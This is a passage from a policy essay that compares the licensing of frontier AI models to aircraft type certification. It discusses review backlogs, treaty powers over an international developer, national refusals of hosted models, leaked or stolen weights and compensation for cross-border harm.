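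If the international developer released a model every 49 working days, even a binding certificate would take longer than the gap between releases. If approval took 80 working days, each new model would arrive 31 working days before the regulators finished reviewing the previous one. If it took 150, they would usually have three models under review at once.

National licences would also overwhelm the smaller regulators. Licensing five models a year would require 900 specialist-days from each country, but a regulator with three specialists who each work 220 days a year can supply only 660. Its backlog would grow every year unless it hired more staff or accepted more of the joint review. Validating five certificates instead would take 300 specialist-days.

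The six-week update gives the regulators the same problem sooner. If it were a basic change, the states would have to approve it within 15 working days of receiving a complete application. Approving it as a non-basic change could easily take longer than the 30 working days the developer took to produce it, even if the specialists examined only what had changed.

The ranking depends heavily on how much of the examination each state repeats. If states that validated a certificate re-examined three-tenths of the model instead of one-tenth, they would do as much work as under national licences. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of mistakes. A binding certificate takes little work partly because only one organisation looks for problems, so an error it misses reaches all twenty states.

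### A developer with no home regulator

Aircraft projects that involve several countries still have a state of design. The FAA and EASA recognise joint ventures between firms from different countries. When the designer is in one authority's territory and the factory is in the other's, the two authorities may write a special arrangement to settle who is accountable. CFM has two states of design, but each state has legal power over one of its parent companies.

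The procedures also cover cases where the authorities cannot agree on transferring a state of design's responsibilities. The certificating authority may then revoke the certificate and notify the other countries concerned that nobody holds the design approval now. For AI, the best remedy is probably to follow the same principle and refuse to approve a model until someone is responsible for it.

The founding treaty should therefore name one regulator for the developer and give it the right to enter data centres, demand documents, impose fines and order a shutdown. The three states that host the servers should have to enforce the regulator's orders in their courts. The members should also set money aside to pay for safety work if they dissolve the developer. Without these powers, an international certificate would depend on the developer's willingness to comply.

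The same twenty governments would own the developer and run the body that approves its models. Each would have paid for the model and would lose money or prestige if the body rejected it. Separating the two organisations, as the United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion, would help but would not remove the governments' shared interest in approval. National licences would have the same weakness, because every regulator would work for a government that owns part of the developer.

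Trager and colleagues recommend a board that includes technical experts, civil society and countries with and without frontier AI, to make it harder for governments to use the organisation for political ends. The twenty states could go further and reserve some seats for countries with no share in the developer. They could also give the certifying body a fixed budget for several years and make it publish its reasons for each approval. Most usefully, they could pay for at least two outside testing teams that answer to neither the developer nor its owners. If the body had to publish the teams' results, it would be hard to ignore a team that found the power-grid flaw before release.

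### Refusing a model that arrives over the internet

A refusal in Kenya matters only if Kenyans cannot easily use the model anyway, and the model will not pass through customs. The lack of a physical delivery need not be a major legal obstacle, because the FAA and EASA define import as an authority's acceptance of a product into its regulatory system and do not mention physical delivery. Kenya could define import as offering the model to people in Kenya, and make the developer responsible for withholding it if Kenya refuses approval.

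The developer can block connections and payment cards from Kenya, but people can disguise their location, and some might unknowingly use the model through an app from a company in Uganda. Before the developer gets its first approval, the treaty should require it to show that it can cut off access in a single country. The developer's contracts should also require companies that build on the model to respect refusals, and Kenya's regulator could check by trying to open accounts from Nairobi. These measures would stop most ordinary use, though a determined user could still get around them.

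A restriction can work badly when the developer is not prepared for it, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic had to disable both models for Americans too, because the order covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

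The episode also shows that governments have very unequal power to stop a hosted model. The United States could cut off users everywhere because the developer was an American company. Kenya could not do this to an international developer with servers in other countries. The three host states could stop the model for all twenty members whatever the treaty said about approval, so the members should agree in advance when a host state may do this and how quickly it must give its reasons.

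### Copied weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the only copies of the model. If the developer or a thief published the weights, nobody could recall them. National registers list the owners of aircraft that need a correction, but nobody would know how many people had downloaded the model. Trager and colleagues note that using a model takes much less computing power than building one, so these people would not need a large data centre.

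If the weights were copied, Kenya's refusal would largely lose its effect. The developer could no longer block Kenyan users, and anyone with suitable hardware could remove the safeguards or train the model further. When the power-grid flaw was discovered, the developer could correct its own service, but the copies would keep working as before.

The twenty states should therefore decide on publication of the weights separately from permission to offer the model online. They could require all twenty to agree to publication, because one state's approval would in effect bind the others permanently. But this would give each member a veto, and some countries would resent depending on the developer's servers. As a compromise, the states could wait until the model had been in public use for a fixed period, then have regulators test it again with its safeguards removed.

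Theft requires a different remedy, which is to make security a condition of every certificate. In September 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company below that level is unlikely to keep out criminal gangs or stop dishonest employees. Companies' security may have improved since then.

Belfield adds that companies may need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels. An international developer has no single country to ask, and its members may not want each other's agencies inside its data centres. The members would probably have to choose one or two host states that the others trusted, and accept that those states would know more about the model than anyone else.

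### Harm in countries that refused

Even a perfectly enforced refusal would only partly protect Kenya. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system designed it, and that propaganda and fraudulent emails can target people in any country. An attacker in another member state could use the approved model against Kenya's power grid, and Kenya would suffer the harm without having had the model's benefits.

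A foreign aircraft can also crash in a country that never approved its design. The problem is milder in aviation because a country can close its airspace to an aircraft type, as Canada did with the 737 MAX, but cannot keep out the effects of everything that people abroad do with a model.

The best available remedy is to let each country decide on some risks and have the states decide on others together. Weak Kiswahili safeguards against fraud mainly endanger Kiswahili speakers, so Kenya should have the final decision on whether those safeguards are adequate for use in Kenya. Help with attacks on power grids endangers every country, so for such risks the states should set one strict limit and forbid any member to deploy a model that exceeds it, even if that member would accept the danger.

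Countries that refuse a model should still have a say over this limit. They should also receive all incident reports and be able to demand a new review if they have evidence of cross-border harm. A compensation fund, financed from the developer's revenue, could pay for damage in countries that had not approved the model. It would be hard to prove which model an attacker had used, so the developer should keep secure records of dangerous requests for investigators to examine. These records would not help with stolen copies, so in those cases the fund might have to pay without such proof.
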